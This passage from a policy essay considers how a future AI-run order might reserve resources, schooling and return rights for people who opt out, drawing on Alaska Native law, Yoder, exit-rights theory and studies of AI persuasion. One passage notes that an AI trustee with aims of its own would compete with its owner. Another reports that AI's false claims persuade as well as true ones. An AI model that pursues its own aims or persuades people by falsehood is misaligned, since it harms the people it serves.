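The simplest reserve is an amount of some resource that nobody else may use. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for every living person, to the nearest order of magnitude. Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies gives two or three per person. kh suggests that the amount set aside should perhaps depend on how many people leave, and would consider it a massive failure if anyone now alive ended up with less than a thousandth of an equal share. On kh's count, a thousandth of an equal share is a hundredth of a galaxy, so 10,000 leavers could claim 100 galaxies, while equal shares would give them about 100,000.

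A block like this keeps its share of the universe's raw materials, but it may be worth very little when Ana returns. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources now earn about 5 percent of the world's income. They expect that figure to approach 100 percent once industry has filled the available space, but it could stay low for a long time before then. A claim on a distant galaxy would then be worth little in year 30, even if it became very valuable millions of years later. A block of machines would be valuable at first but lose its value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year. At that rate, they would be worth about 1/44,000 of their original value after three decades.

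People who leave may also sell their claims on space. Ana, who is sure at 30 that she will never come back, has good reason to trade her claim to a galaxy for a tractor. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* compares tradable claims on space to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The proposed remedy is a share that nobody can sell, use as collateral or lease for a thousand years, much as people now cannot sell an organ or sign away most pension rights. Ana could not trade such a share for the tractor, but she would still have it if she changed her mind. The rule would also protect her son, who would have had no say in the sale.

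The AI order would have to mark out the reserved block of resources early, and the block also needs a guard. *How to make the future better* warns that whoever first grabs unowned resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Courts would be useless over long distances, since news of a theft in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore suggests that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian would stay more powerful than the colony around it, stop anyone from seizing other people's resources, and otherwise leave the colonists alone.

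Such guardians could keep a promise, or preserve a mistake, for longer than any government has lasted. Forethought admits that the plan would lock in whatever rules the guardians were given. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only a narrow code. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, perhaps by a universal vote. If the first version of the rules omitted people who had opted out, they would need to learn of the omission and get a vote before they could correct it.

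### A trust that competes for people who are away

The most developed idea for a trust comes from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. The idea is to separate deliberation (working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements) from competition (making money, building industry, winning elections and fighting wars). At present, anyone who stops competing to think falls behind. Everyone could agree to pause, but the pause would have to halt economic development as well as war, because growth also gives one side an advantage.

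One proposal is to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Each person would have an AI that earned money, protected her and built up influence she could later use for any purpose, while she lived and thought at a human pace. If the AI shielded her well enough, her conclusions would not depend on who was winning the competition outside. Supporters expect some people to deliberate for years or decades, and guess that faster-moving parties would agree early on to spare them a crippling loss.

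The idea was meant for people who want time to reflect rather than people who reject AI, but it fits Ana well. She would sign instructions at the border, and an AI would invest for her until she returned or died. Her share of total wealth might even grow, because people inside spend part of what they earn while her trust would reinvest everything. If investments returned 35 percent a year and spending held total growth to 30 percent, her share would triple in 30 years. Trammell and Patel expect the most patient savers to end up with most of the wealth, and Ana would be among them if her trust spent nothing while she was away.

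A small trust would probably earn less than that. Trammell and Patel note that large investors get better returns, partly because they can buy into fast-growing companies before they go public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The 10,000 settlers could narrow the gap by pooling their savings.

Taxes might cost them more. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital to limit inequality, and the pooled fund would be taxed as if it were one very rich person unless the law counted its beneficiaries separately. They also discuss requiring people to spend at a minimum rate, with the state confiscating any shortfall. That rule would ruin an owner who was away. American foundations must generally pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, and even that rate would leave a trust after 30 years with only 21 percent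 of what it would otherwise have held.

Critics of decoupling argue that the arrangement fails if the AI has aims of its own, because it then competes with its owner. They add that even an honest AI may not know what its owner wants. As competition produces stranger weapons, contracts and kinds of property, the AI will face choices she never considered, and it can learn her wishes only by asking her, which is impossible if she has settled elsewhere and refused contact. She would have to leave simple instructions, such as to preserve her share at moderate risk, and the AI might then make money from something she would hate.

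Competition also discourages bad thinking, since communities that badly misjudge the world tend to lose resources to those that don't. A trust would remove that penalty. One critic thinks people could waste more than half of the future's potential value by reasoning badly, while the idea's main defender guesses about 20 percent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Another commenter wonders whether people would argue carefully at all if they no longer needed to win status or allies. These are fair worries about giving the universe to people under no pressure, but they matter much less for 10,000 settlers, whose mistakes would waste only their own small portion.

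Reunion could also be difficult because groups that have thought separately for a long time may distrust each other, since either may have turned hostile. They might need to share records of their history before they could bargain in good faith. The defenders also concede that a fair bargain is easiest before anyone knows who will end up with the power. The terms of Ana's trust should therefore be settled by year 0, while the people who stay are still unsure how well they will do and whether they will want to leave too.

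### Resources on loan

The AI order could instead lend the leavers' resources to people inside, who would have to return them when an owner asks. This would avoid leaving the resources idle for centuries, and the borrowers could pay rent into a trust.

The difficulty with lending comes when the owner asks for the resources back. A family that has lived on Ana's land for thirty years will not want to move, and many people would sympathize with them. If the borrowers may return something equivalent, the contract has to define "equivalent". Repaying the original value would leave Ana with 1/2,600 of her former share, whereas repaying the original share would make the loan as good as a trust that kept pace with growth. Short leases would help, because borrowers would build less on land they might soon lose. The lender would also need to be able to handle many claims at once. A society of billions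 could cope if all 10,000 people from the settlement applied in the same month after a failed harvest, but it might not cope if a billion people had left and applied together.

Leaving some resources undivided would make it possible to give returning people a share without evicting anyone. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* mentions a plan to distribute 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. Someone who returned in year 90 could join the second round on the same terms as everyone else. Ana, returning in year 30, would have to wait 70 years for that round and would need an income until then.

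### A list that closed in 1971

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act is an example of a government dividing resources among the people alive on a particular day. In 1971 Congress ended the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. It put most of the land and money into 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. American citizens with at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry could enrol if they were alive on December 18, 1971, when the Act became law. Nearly 80,000 people enrolled. Each received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation.

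A child born the next day received no shares and could get them only from a relative, usually by inheritance. As a result, two siblings could grow up in the same house with only the older one owning part of the settlement.

The Act also barred people from selling their shares for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many Native people feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and acquire their land. So in 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The same law let shareholders vote to issue new shares to Native people born after the cut-off, and to people who had qualified in 1971 but had not enrolled.

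Several corporations used this power. Shareholders of Doyon, which covers much of Alaska's interior, voted in 1992 to admit people born up to that year. That vote set a second cut-off, and they voted again in 2007 to admit people born later. Sealaska's shareholders opened their corporation to younger people in 2007, and Calista's did the same in 2015. Some other corporations kept the original list for decades. Many of the new shares last only for the holder's lifetime, which limits how much they dilute the old ones.

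These votes are encouraging because they cost the voters money. If 10,000 shareholders admit 10,000 more on equal terms, each original owner's stake falls by half. But the Alaskan shareholders were mostly voting on their own children and grandchildren, while people inside an AI order would be voting on strangers whose parents had rejected their way of life. The wait could also be long. In Alaska, a young person in the position of Ana's son might have waited 20 to 44 years for such a vote, and longer in some regions. The original terms should therefore include a right to claim, so that it doesn't depend on later generosity.

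Native people living outside Alaska did worse in one respect. They could join a thirteenth regional corporation, but it received money and no land, and the state dissolved it in 2013. Land would not have guaranteed good management, but it gave the other corporations an asset that could outlast bad investments.

### Payments for length of residence

An AI order might also pay people according to how long they have lived under it. Alaska tried this with its Permanent Fund, which holds part of the state's oil income. Under a 1980 law, each adult would receive one unit of the annual dividend for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. The first units were worth $50 each, so a resident of one year would get $50 and someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050.

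Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled for them eight to one. Alaska argued that the law gave people a reason to stay, encouraged them to support careful management of the fund, and recognized residents' past contributions. The majority answered that payments for years before 1980 could not influence what people had already done. It also held that a state may not divide its benefits among citizens according to their past contributions, because the same reasoning would let it ration public services and would create permanent classes of citizens based on when they arrived. Alaska switched to equal dividends and paid $1,000 to each eligible resident that year. Newcomers must still live there for a time before they qualify.

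Under the Zobel model, Ana would wait for a qualifying period and then receive the same payment as her neighbours, with nothing for the years she was away. The ruling governs how American states treat their citizens, so it would not help someone classed as a foreigner under the AI order. But its reasoning about contributions seems stronger where machines produce the wealth. An Alaskan of 1959 could claim to have helped build the state, whereas someone who spent 30 years collecting dividends from an automated economy has a weaker claim to have contributed. He could still say that he lived through the dangers of the transition while Ana avoided them. Whether people who chose to leave deserve compensation for what they missed is a separate question.

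### Who has a claim, and how much to set aside

The 10,000 leavers are about one in 800,000 of the people now alive. If the AI order promised only to support them at the standard of living they had when they left, four average shares of wealth would cover all of them in year 30, when average wealth is 2,600 times higher. Giving them equal shares would take one 800,000th of total wealth, still far below the 1 percent that Alexander considers a modest amount to redistribute.

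Descendants make it harder to decide how much to reserve. If the settlement grew by 3 percent a year, it would have about 24,000 people in year 30 and 192,000 in year 100. The AI order could reserve a full share for each of them, which by year 100 would take about 1/42,000 of the total if the population inside stayed the same. Or it could reserve one share for each founder and let the founder's descendants divide it. By year 100 the average descendant would then have about 5 percent of an equal share, and an only child would have much more than someone with nine siblings.

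Neither rule works well forever. At 3 percent a year, the settlement's population would grow almost seven trillion-fold in a thousand years, so no government could promise an equal share to every future descendant. Dividing the founders' shares keeps the total fixed, but people whose grandparents had many children get less. Economic growth makes it cheap to guarantee every returner a good income, but it can't create more land, energy or galaxies. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee that income and divide only the claims on those resources among families.

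If people could copy themselves, distributing resources per person would be easy to abuse. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* pointed out that people could win later rounds of distribution by cloning themselves, and the essay's author suggested treating all clones of one person as a single claimant. Under that rule, a person who left and her copy who stayed would have to divide one share when they parted.

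The register of claimants also has to include people who did not leave with a group, such as someone who stayed in her own house but refused the dividend, and people from elsewhere who married into the settlement. In Alaska, Congress had to make provision for people who had missed enrolment, 16 years after the cut-off. An AI order could reduce such omissions by recording everyone alive in year 0, regardless of their choice, and accepting proof of descent from anyone on the list. Its reserve would then need a margin for claimants it had not counted. The group is so small that the order could double the whole reserve and still set aside only one part in 400,000 for the founders.

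## Providing for children born to people who opted out

Ana chose to leave the AI order, but her son was born in the settlement in year 8 and made no such choice. If he asks to join in year 30, he will be entering for the first time. He never agreed to the terms of his mother's departure, so they are a poor guide to what he is owed.

He is in much the same position as the young islander on North Sentinel who would rather live elsewhere. The reader of the right-to-normalcy proposal who raised that objection added that a child born into a superintelligent society might likewise want an ordinary life and have nowhere to live one. Another reader thought that each islander should get an informed choice as soon as someone can offer one without wrecking the islanders' lives.

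### Asking the newborn or the adult

An AI that acted on each islander's idealized values instead of making her the offer would first have to decide which point in her life to take those values from. The reader who raised the objection guessed that a newborn's idealized values, if a newborn has any, would nearly always favour the more advanced life. A newborn has no religion or friends to weigh against better health and a longer life. An adult islander's idealized values would rarely favour leaving, and they would certainly not include having every child taken from the island.

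The AI would therefore largely determine the answer by choosing the age at which it consulted the child. If it consulted Ana's son at birth, it would take him from her that week. If it consulted him at 22, it might conclude that the settlement had made him someone who belongs there, even though he was at the border asking to join the world outside. At any age in between, the answer would mostly depend on how much his upbringing had shaped him by then.

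A guarantee that starts when a person requests it avoids this for adults, but a baby cannot make a request, so someone has to keep the choice available until the child can.

### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this duty its best-known form in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), published in the yearbook *Philosophy of Education*, explains that Feinberg separates two kinds of children's rights. Dependency rights are claims to food, shelter, care and protection. Rights-in-trust are freedoms that a child can use only as an adult but that other people can destroy before then. For example, a baby cannot walk, but someone who cuts off its legs violates its future right to do so. Adults hold these rights in trust, protecting them partly from the child's own rashness and partly from parents. When a court has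 to step in, Feinberg wants it to ensure that the child reaches adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

Feinberg's example is clear because the injury takes away something the child would otherwise have had, but enhancement is harder to classify. If some improvement to memory works only when it begins in early childhood, and Ana refuses it for her son, she leaves him with the kind of memory humans have always had. Yet if life inside assumes that improvement, her refusal may limit his prospects there as much as an injury would. Accepting it could make it harder for him to stay in the settlement, since a boy with a greatly altered mind might find life there unbearable. Neither Ana nor a trustee could keep both futures fully open to him.

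Ordinary upbringing has the same difficulty in a milder form, because every childhood makes some lives easier to reach than others. In *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right to an open future, whether as a ban on closing options or as a duty to provide them. He argues that the justified claims made in its name follow from children's interests or from other, undisputed rights. His approach is easier to write into a guarantee, which could list specific things a child needs, such as literacy and basic medical care, without counting how many futures remain open. It would be less useful against parents who sincerely think that their son's main interest is never seeing the AI order.

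### The Amish school case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the standard legal test of how far such parents may go. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from Amish and Amish Mennonite churches kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. Their lawyer had offered a compromise already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school three hours a week and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent refused on the ground that this was not substantially equivalent to local schooling.

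The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, had testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy their church community in the United States, and Wisconsin did not dispute the evidence. High school would take teenagers away from home in the years when they were supposed to learn farm work and prepare for baptism. The majority thought one or two more years of classes would bring little benefit by comparison. It held that the extra schooling might be necessary to prepare a child for life in modern society, but that this reasoning did not apply to a child being prepared for life in a separate farming community.

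Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave the Amish and be badly equipped for life outside. The majority called this highly speculative. The trial record contained no specific evidence of how many people left or that those who did became a burden, and the justices thought reliable, hard-working people would easily find jobs.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the interests of the parents and the state but had not asked the children. He wrote that a boy who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition, and that without schooling he would be "forever barred" from the modern world. Only one of the children, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said her religion was the only reason she had stopped going to school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling on her father but wanted new hearings for the other two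 families. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had shown any child wanted to go to high school. It did not decide what should happen if a child did want to go.

Douglas was right that the ruling made a decision for the children, but a hearing would have protected them less than he hoped, because a girl of 15 who has spent her life among people who reject high school can truthfully say that she rejects it too. The majority also made the good point that if the state insisted on two more years of school to save a child from her parents, it would be steering her religious future, just as they were.

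*Yoder* would help Ana's settlement less than it helped the Amish. The Court protected a three-century-old religious way of life and doubted that many other groups could make the same case. It also wrote that someone who rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify. Douglas objected to that distinction. Many people who leave an AI order would probably have reasons closer to Thoreau's than to those of the Amish, and their community would be new.

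The Court's optimism about leavers also depended on an economy with jobs for farm hands and carpenters. Ana's son could not rely on finding such work where machines do nearly all of it. He might not need a job, but he would still have to understand the society well enough to use his rights there. Justice Byron White, who joined the majority, found the case close even though each child had eight years of schooling. He wrote that the case would have been very different if the religion had forbidden all schooling.

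### Rights of exit that people can use

Political theorists usually deal with this conflict by giving members of a group a right to leave it, but they disagree about how much that right includes. Chandran Kukathas defends a formal right, which mainly requires that nobody stop a person from leaving. Susan Moller Okin argued for a realistic one in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She held that anyone who defends group rights on liberal grounds must let the individual's right to leave override all of those rights. A woman who has little schooling and no property, married young, and learned from childhood that her place was in the home can hardly use a formal right to leave. A Boston Review essay discussing Okin's work also calls exit crucial but insufficient, because of what some girls have been taught.

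William Galston, who is more willing than Okin to leave traditional communities alone, also thinks that a formal right to leave isn't enough. For the right to be meaningful, he says, people must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing and similar pressure, and be able to take part effectively in at least one other way of life. Ana's son could fail the first condition if the settlement keeps the AI order secret. He could meet the first three and still fail the last if life in the AI order requires abilities he never had the chance to develop.

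Communities reply that meeting these conditions can destroy the community that people are supposed to be free to leave. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, takes this objection seriously. Schools that train children to question everything, or inheritance laws rewritten so that every member can afford to go, may leave a traditional community with little control over its own life. Members who are happy there then lose something for the benefit of those who are not. She cites the political theorist Jacob Levy, who holds that a culture people can leave without losing anything is not a culture at all.

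Ben-Porath would keep a narrow right of exit that protects basic human rights, and add what she calls entrance paths. These policies would help adults join the wider society's work, leisure and civic life, much as some countries help legal immigrants. The wider society would do most of the adapting, and the community would keep its schools.

An AI order could afford entrance paths far more easily than any present government, and it could teach a newcomer better than a rural high school could have taught him at 15. But these paths begin only when an adult arrives, so they don't help a young man who has never heard that he may come, and they start too late for abilities that are hard to acquire in adulthood.

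Mazie argues in *Consenting Adults?* (2005) that theorists who favour toleration vastly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, and that theorists who favour autonomy fail to see how much intervention it would take to provide one. If he is right, an open border is not enough for the AI order to conclude that the settlement treats its children fairly.

### What happens to people who leave

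Mazie's example is rumspringa, the period starting at age 16 when Amish churches release teenagers from church rules. For a year or more, the teenagers can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before they decide whether to be baptized. Few societies come as close to offering their children a supervised look at life outside.

Most children raised Amish eventually join the church. Erraticus' *How to Keep Jews Jewish by Being More Like the Amish* (2016) puts the share at more than 80 percent, and more than 90 percent in some communities, but cites no study for either figure. Older figures vary much more. Douglas's opinion in *Yoder* cites Hostetler's observation that 30 percent had left one Pennsylvania church, and reports by others of rates up to 50 percent. These figures come from different churches and decades, so they don't establish a trend.

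Erraticus attributes the high retention to free choice, reasoning that people are happier with a life they chose. That may be part of the reason, but a 16-year-old who tries the outside world with an eighth-grade education, and with everyone he loves still in the community, can't compare the two lives on equal terms. Some of those who join are content, and some presumably join because they expect to fail elsewhere. Those who leave are a selected group too, and may have been unhappier or better prepared than their neighbours. Retention rates therefore don't show how many would have left with more schooling or more help.

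Leaving can go badly. Ben-Porath describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left by choice, and the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many went through unemployment, substance abuse and isolation. She adds that their example may discourage other boys from leaving, so a right to leave that comes with no help can reduce the freedom it is meant to protect. Expelled boys will probably do worse than people who planned their departure, so their troubles overstate the risk for someone like Ana's son.

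### The Lowen case

Yochonon (or Yohanan) Lowen and his wife, Clara Wasserstein, grew up among the Tash, a Hasidic Jewish community of about 3,000 people in Boisbriand, north of Montreal. They left in 2010, when they were in their early thirties and had been married for 14 years. They had four children. In 2016 they sued the Quebec government, several religious schools and organizations, and the community's rabbi over the education they had received.

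In *Demande introductive d'instance en jugement déclaratoire*, Lowen and Wasserstein (2016) gave the Quebec Superior Court an account of their schooling. From the age of 10 to 16, Lowen studied the Talmud from seven in the morning until six in the evening, six days a week. He had less than six hours a week of basic mathematics and English, and no French, history, geography or science. Quebec's official curriculum required at least 25 hours of secular teaching a week. Wasserstein had six to ten hours until she was 13, when community authorities decided she knew enough and exempted her from secular lessons so that she could help her mother in the afternoons. Teachers forbade pupils to visit the public library or to read newspapers, even at home.

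When the couple left, they could not speak French and knew only a little English. They had no school diplomas and had finished secondary school without learning what the St. Lawrence River was, although it flows past Montreal. They had trouble finding work and were living on social assistance when they sued. The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple's suit over lack of secular education* reports their testimony that they had been underemployed for years.

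The couple asked the court to declare that the schools were breaking the law and that the government was also breaking it by tolerating them. They sought no damages. The government already knew about schools without permits in 1992, when an official told Quebec's legislature that a count the year before had found about 40 of them, with roughly 2,000 pupils. At the trial in February 2020, a former education department employee testified that the department had known about the boys' schooling for decades but had limited legal power to investigate, according to Global News' *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate religious education* (2020).

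Justice Martin Castonguay dismissed the case that December. According to the couple's lawyers, in TJL's *Illegal hasidic schools*, he accepted that the couple had not received the education the law entitled them to, and he criticized Tash leaders for resisting the government's efforts. But he found that the department had acted within the laws of the time. Quebec had strengthened those laws in 2017, and an agreement now let Hasidic families register their children as home-schooled, with local school boards supervising. The judge called this agreement a success, though Global News mentions no test results or other measure of its success. Courts should issue declarations only about problems that are "real and current", and he thought Quebec had dealt with this one. TJL writes that the children now receive more education than their parents did, but that the couple still worry about full-time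 religious schools. The couple did not appeal.

One couple's experience can't show how leavers usually fare, especially since people who have done well outside have less reason to sue. The case is more useful for the question it left open, which is whether Quebec owed the couple French lessons, a late education or money. The court didn't have to decide this because they sought only a declaration. The improvements that defeated their claim helped younger children but came more than twenty years too late for the couple.

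Whether the wider society owes leavers the ability to join depends partly on its own role in their upbringing. Quebec had made schooling compulsory but had not enforced this for these children, so it was partly responsible for the result. An AI order that agreed in year 0 to leave the settlement's schools alone would also be partly responsible, even if it broke no rule, because it would have given Ana a freedom whose burdens fall partly on her son. A defender of the AI order could answer that it only respected Ana's wishes, and that her son should take any complaint to her. But she cannot give him the education he missed, whereas the AI order could do so using almost none of its resources. It therefore owes him more than it would owe an immigrant from a country it had never dealt with.

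### What to promise a child

The most basic provision is to teach every child that the AI order exists, that they may ask to join it, and how to ask. A firewall would prevent even this. One suggested rule for dealing with people who want to be left alone is to answer their requests without advertising, for example by giving a calculus textbook to someone who wishes she were better at mathematics, or a spaceship ticket to someone who would like to leave. That works for adults who know what to ask for, but children first have to be told, truthfully, what they can ask for. Some people who would let Christian home schools continue in the year 3000 still want the pupils to be able to find out which of their lessons are false.

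The Tash rules on libraries and newspapers suggest that the message shouldn't have to pass through the school. Someone from outside could meet each child privately at 12, which for Ana's son would be in year 20. Losing control of that one conversation would be a real loss for people who left so that their children would not grow up comparing their lives with the alternative, but it is hard to see what right they would have to prevent the meeting.

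Requiring a minimum of schooling would burden the settlement more. According to a footnote in *Yoder*, Thomas Jefferson was reluctant to educate children against their parents' will and proposed making literacy a condition of citizenship instead. That would punish children for their parents' choice, since those who had never learned to read would fail the test at the border. It would be better to require a little schooling in the settlement and provide the rest on arrival. Since the AI order could teach a newcomer most subjects, the compulsory list could be limited to reading, arithmetic, a language that people inside understand and whatever is hard to learn later. Pennsylvania's three hours a week gives some idea of how small the burden on teenagers could be. The settlement would still have to accept inspectors, because Quebec's experience suggests that a rule without them achieves very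 little.

A visit would teach him much more than a lesson would. He could go at 16, in year 24, for a few months or a year, and then come home if he liked. While he was there, the AI order should give him no enhancement that it could not reverse and should not set a superintelligent persuader to work on him, or the visit would amount to recruitment. The settlement's main loss would be the children who did not return. If 80 percent came home and stayed, couples would need an average of 2.5 surviving children to keep the population steady. If only half did, they would need four. The Amish have kept growing despite rumspringa, but their teenagers do not gain another century of life by leaving, as the settlement's could.

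A child's own request must also count from some age, whatever the parents think. Douglas believed that 14-year-olds were close to adults in moral and intellectual maturity. A low age would help with any enhancement that has to start young, but it would also let a child leave for good after a bad quarrel with a parent. A reasonable rule would let children apply in their own right at 18, or earlier if they could satisfy an independent hearing that they understood the choice. The number of hearings would be manageable. Douglas noted that Wisconsin had only 256 school-age Amish children in 1968, and a settlement of 10,000 might have one or two hundred children reaching any given age each year. The right should not expire, so someone who said no at 18 could still say yes at 22. Parents would have to accept that they might lose a teenager they had expected to raise.

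Finally, he needs a claim to support and resources in his own name, which Ana can't waive, sell or spend. This would cost the settlement almost no money, because the AI order would hold the resources. Parents would lose some authority, since a son with an income waiting for him elsewhere doesn't depend on inheriting the farm. It would also require a register of births, because if nobody records his birth in year 8, he will have to prove at 22 who his mother is. A community that wants to be left alone may resist keeping one. In Montreal, a court had to order one religious group to hand over children's names because of concerns about their schooling.

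The claim should include the schooling he missed, and it should not lapse even if the settlement's schools have improved since he left them. Even if the settlers refused everything else, the AI order should insist on the private meeting and the claim. Ana's son could then arrive in year 30 with little idea of how the place worked, but he would know he was allowed to come, and the AI order would bear the cost of teaching him.

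## Offering return to people who have been cut off

A private meeting at age 12 would tell the settlement's children that the AI order exists. Adults who have gone decades without news need something similar. Ana knew in year 0 that she could come back, but by year 30 she may not know whether the promise still stands, what she would be coming back to, or whom to ask. Only the AI order can tell her, and it is vastly more capable than she is. Her right to return is useless if the order stays silent, but if it makes the offer as persuasively as it can, her answer may reflect its skill at persuasion more than her own wishes.

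### What contact has done to isolated peoples

Governments in the Amazon have long had to decide whether to approach people who live apart. For decades, Brazil sent expeditions to make contact whether or not a group wanted it. *A Dangerous Controversy*, by the tribal rights group Survival International, argues that these missions decimated many tribes. Disease and violence wiped out some groups soon after first contact and left only a few survivors in others.

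Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been to protect isolated Indigenous groups from a distance, because contact usually ended in tragedy (Rossini, 2026, *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*). Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, monitors these groups, restricts entry to their land and does not force contact. Brazil has 115 records of such groups but has confirmed only 29 (Oliveira, 2026, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*).

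The American anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) challenged this approach in *Protecting isolated tribes*, a *Science* article that called for "controlled contact". Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarizes their argument that loggers, miners and smugglers will eventually reach every group, so governments should get there first with a plan. Medical staff and cultural translators would stay for at least a year, with enough food and a system for monitoring people's health. Hill adds that people who have come out of isolation often say they hid because they feared outsiders would enslave or kill them.

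Survival International replied that the contacts the anthropologists held up as examples had left many people dead. Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that Funai rejected the proposal in an open letter signed by 18 experts. In *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, the journalist David Hill (2015) argued that controlled contact would violate isolated peoples' rights and threaten their lives.

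Some isolated groups have initiated contact themselves. Wallace (2015), in *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact*, describes recent cases in Peru and Brazil. *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) reports that in November 2026, isolated Awá-Guajá people walked out of the forest in the Brazilian state of Maranhão and accepted food from villagers. The government sent health and monitoring teams, according to *Avistan indígenas Awá-Guajá en aislamiento* (Servindi, 2026). Pinto de Melo (2026), in *As florestas já não protegem os povos isolados?*, argues that the conditions that let them live by their own choices for centuries are disappearing. If they came out because the forest could no longer support them, they did not choose the wider society over their old life, because they could no longer continue that life.

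A superintelligence could plausibly remove the danger of disease by preparing vaccines in advance, or by sending a letter instead of meeting people in person. Encroachment would remain a danger. If the AI order's mines and power stations crowded the settlement, more people would ask to return, but their requests would not show that they preferred life inside. Protecting the land therefore has to start in year 0. Survival International's *Vitória* (2026) reports that workers in Brazil finished marking out the territory of the isolated Kawahiva more than 27 years after the government confirmed that they existed. The AI order would also pose a new danger because, unlike any Brazilian expedition, it might be able to talk Ana into almost anything.

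### Who should make the offer

Nobody can measure how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but researchers have tested current AI models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. One of the most persuasive models moved people's opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, but extra training aimed at persuasion made some models up to 51 percent more persuasive.

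AI also persuades better than the people and advertisements that campaigns now use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In one comparison, a conversation with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

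The researchers then limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

Moving to another society requires action as well as a change of opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect on action was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause, so a settler who half wants to leave might be the easiest to push into leaving.

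One experiment found no such effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 572 people in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Most participants had to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy and convincing than a human one, but their donations did not differ significantly whether they talked to the AI, a human or nobody. The AI had no instructions to push for either answer, and it usually affirmed what the person already planned to do. An AI's goal may matter as much as its skill. Even an adviser meant to be neutral could bias Ana's decision by telling her that whatever she was already inclined to do was sensible.

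These experiments used models much weaker than a superintelligence, but they also involved brief conversations and small stakes, and people may be much harder to talk out of their homes. Since nobody knows which difference matters more, the AI order should keep its most capable systems away from the offer. A person should bring it, preferably someone who grew up in the settlement and left. She should carry a short letter written by people, because reciting a superintelligence's script would still expose the settlement to its persuasion. The settlement should be allowed to send a witness, and nobody should judge the messenger by how many people accept.

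### What the offer should reveal

Critics of Walker and Hill object to their confidence about how isolated people would answer. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* attributes to Walker and Hill the view that isolated people with "full information" would leap at the chance of contact once they realized that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. But full information about an AI order would take longer than a lifetime to read, so somebody has to choose what to include. That choice can determine how people answer, especially if they respond more to the number of claims than to their accuracy.

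Most isolated groups know that outsiders exist. *Are isolated indigenous populations headed toward extinction?* (Walker et al., 2016) describes their dealings with the outside world as intermittent and mostly hostile. But they may not know what outsiders would do to them now. Ana has a similar problem. If she left because she expected superintelligence to abolish privacy, she needs to know whether it did.

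The letter should therefore tell her that she may return, on what terms and how to ask. It should also say what she would probably dislike, which changes she could not undo, and how people who returned earlier have fared, including those who regret it. The settlement's council should add a page that the AI order must not be allowed to edit. Readers apparently can't check the claims against the facts themselves, so an independent checker should be able to do it.

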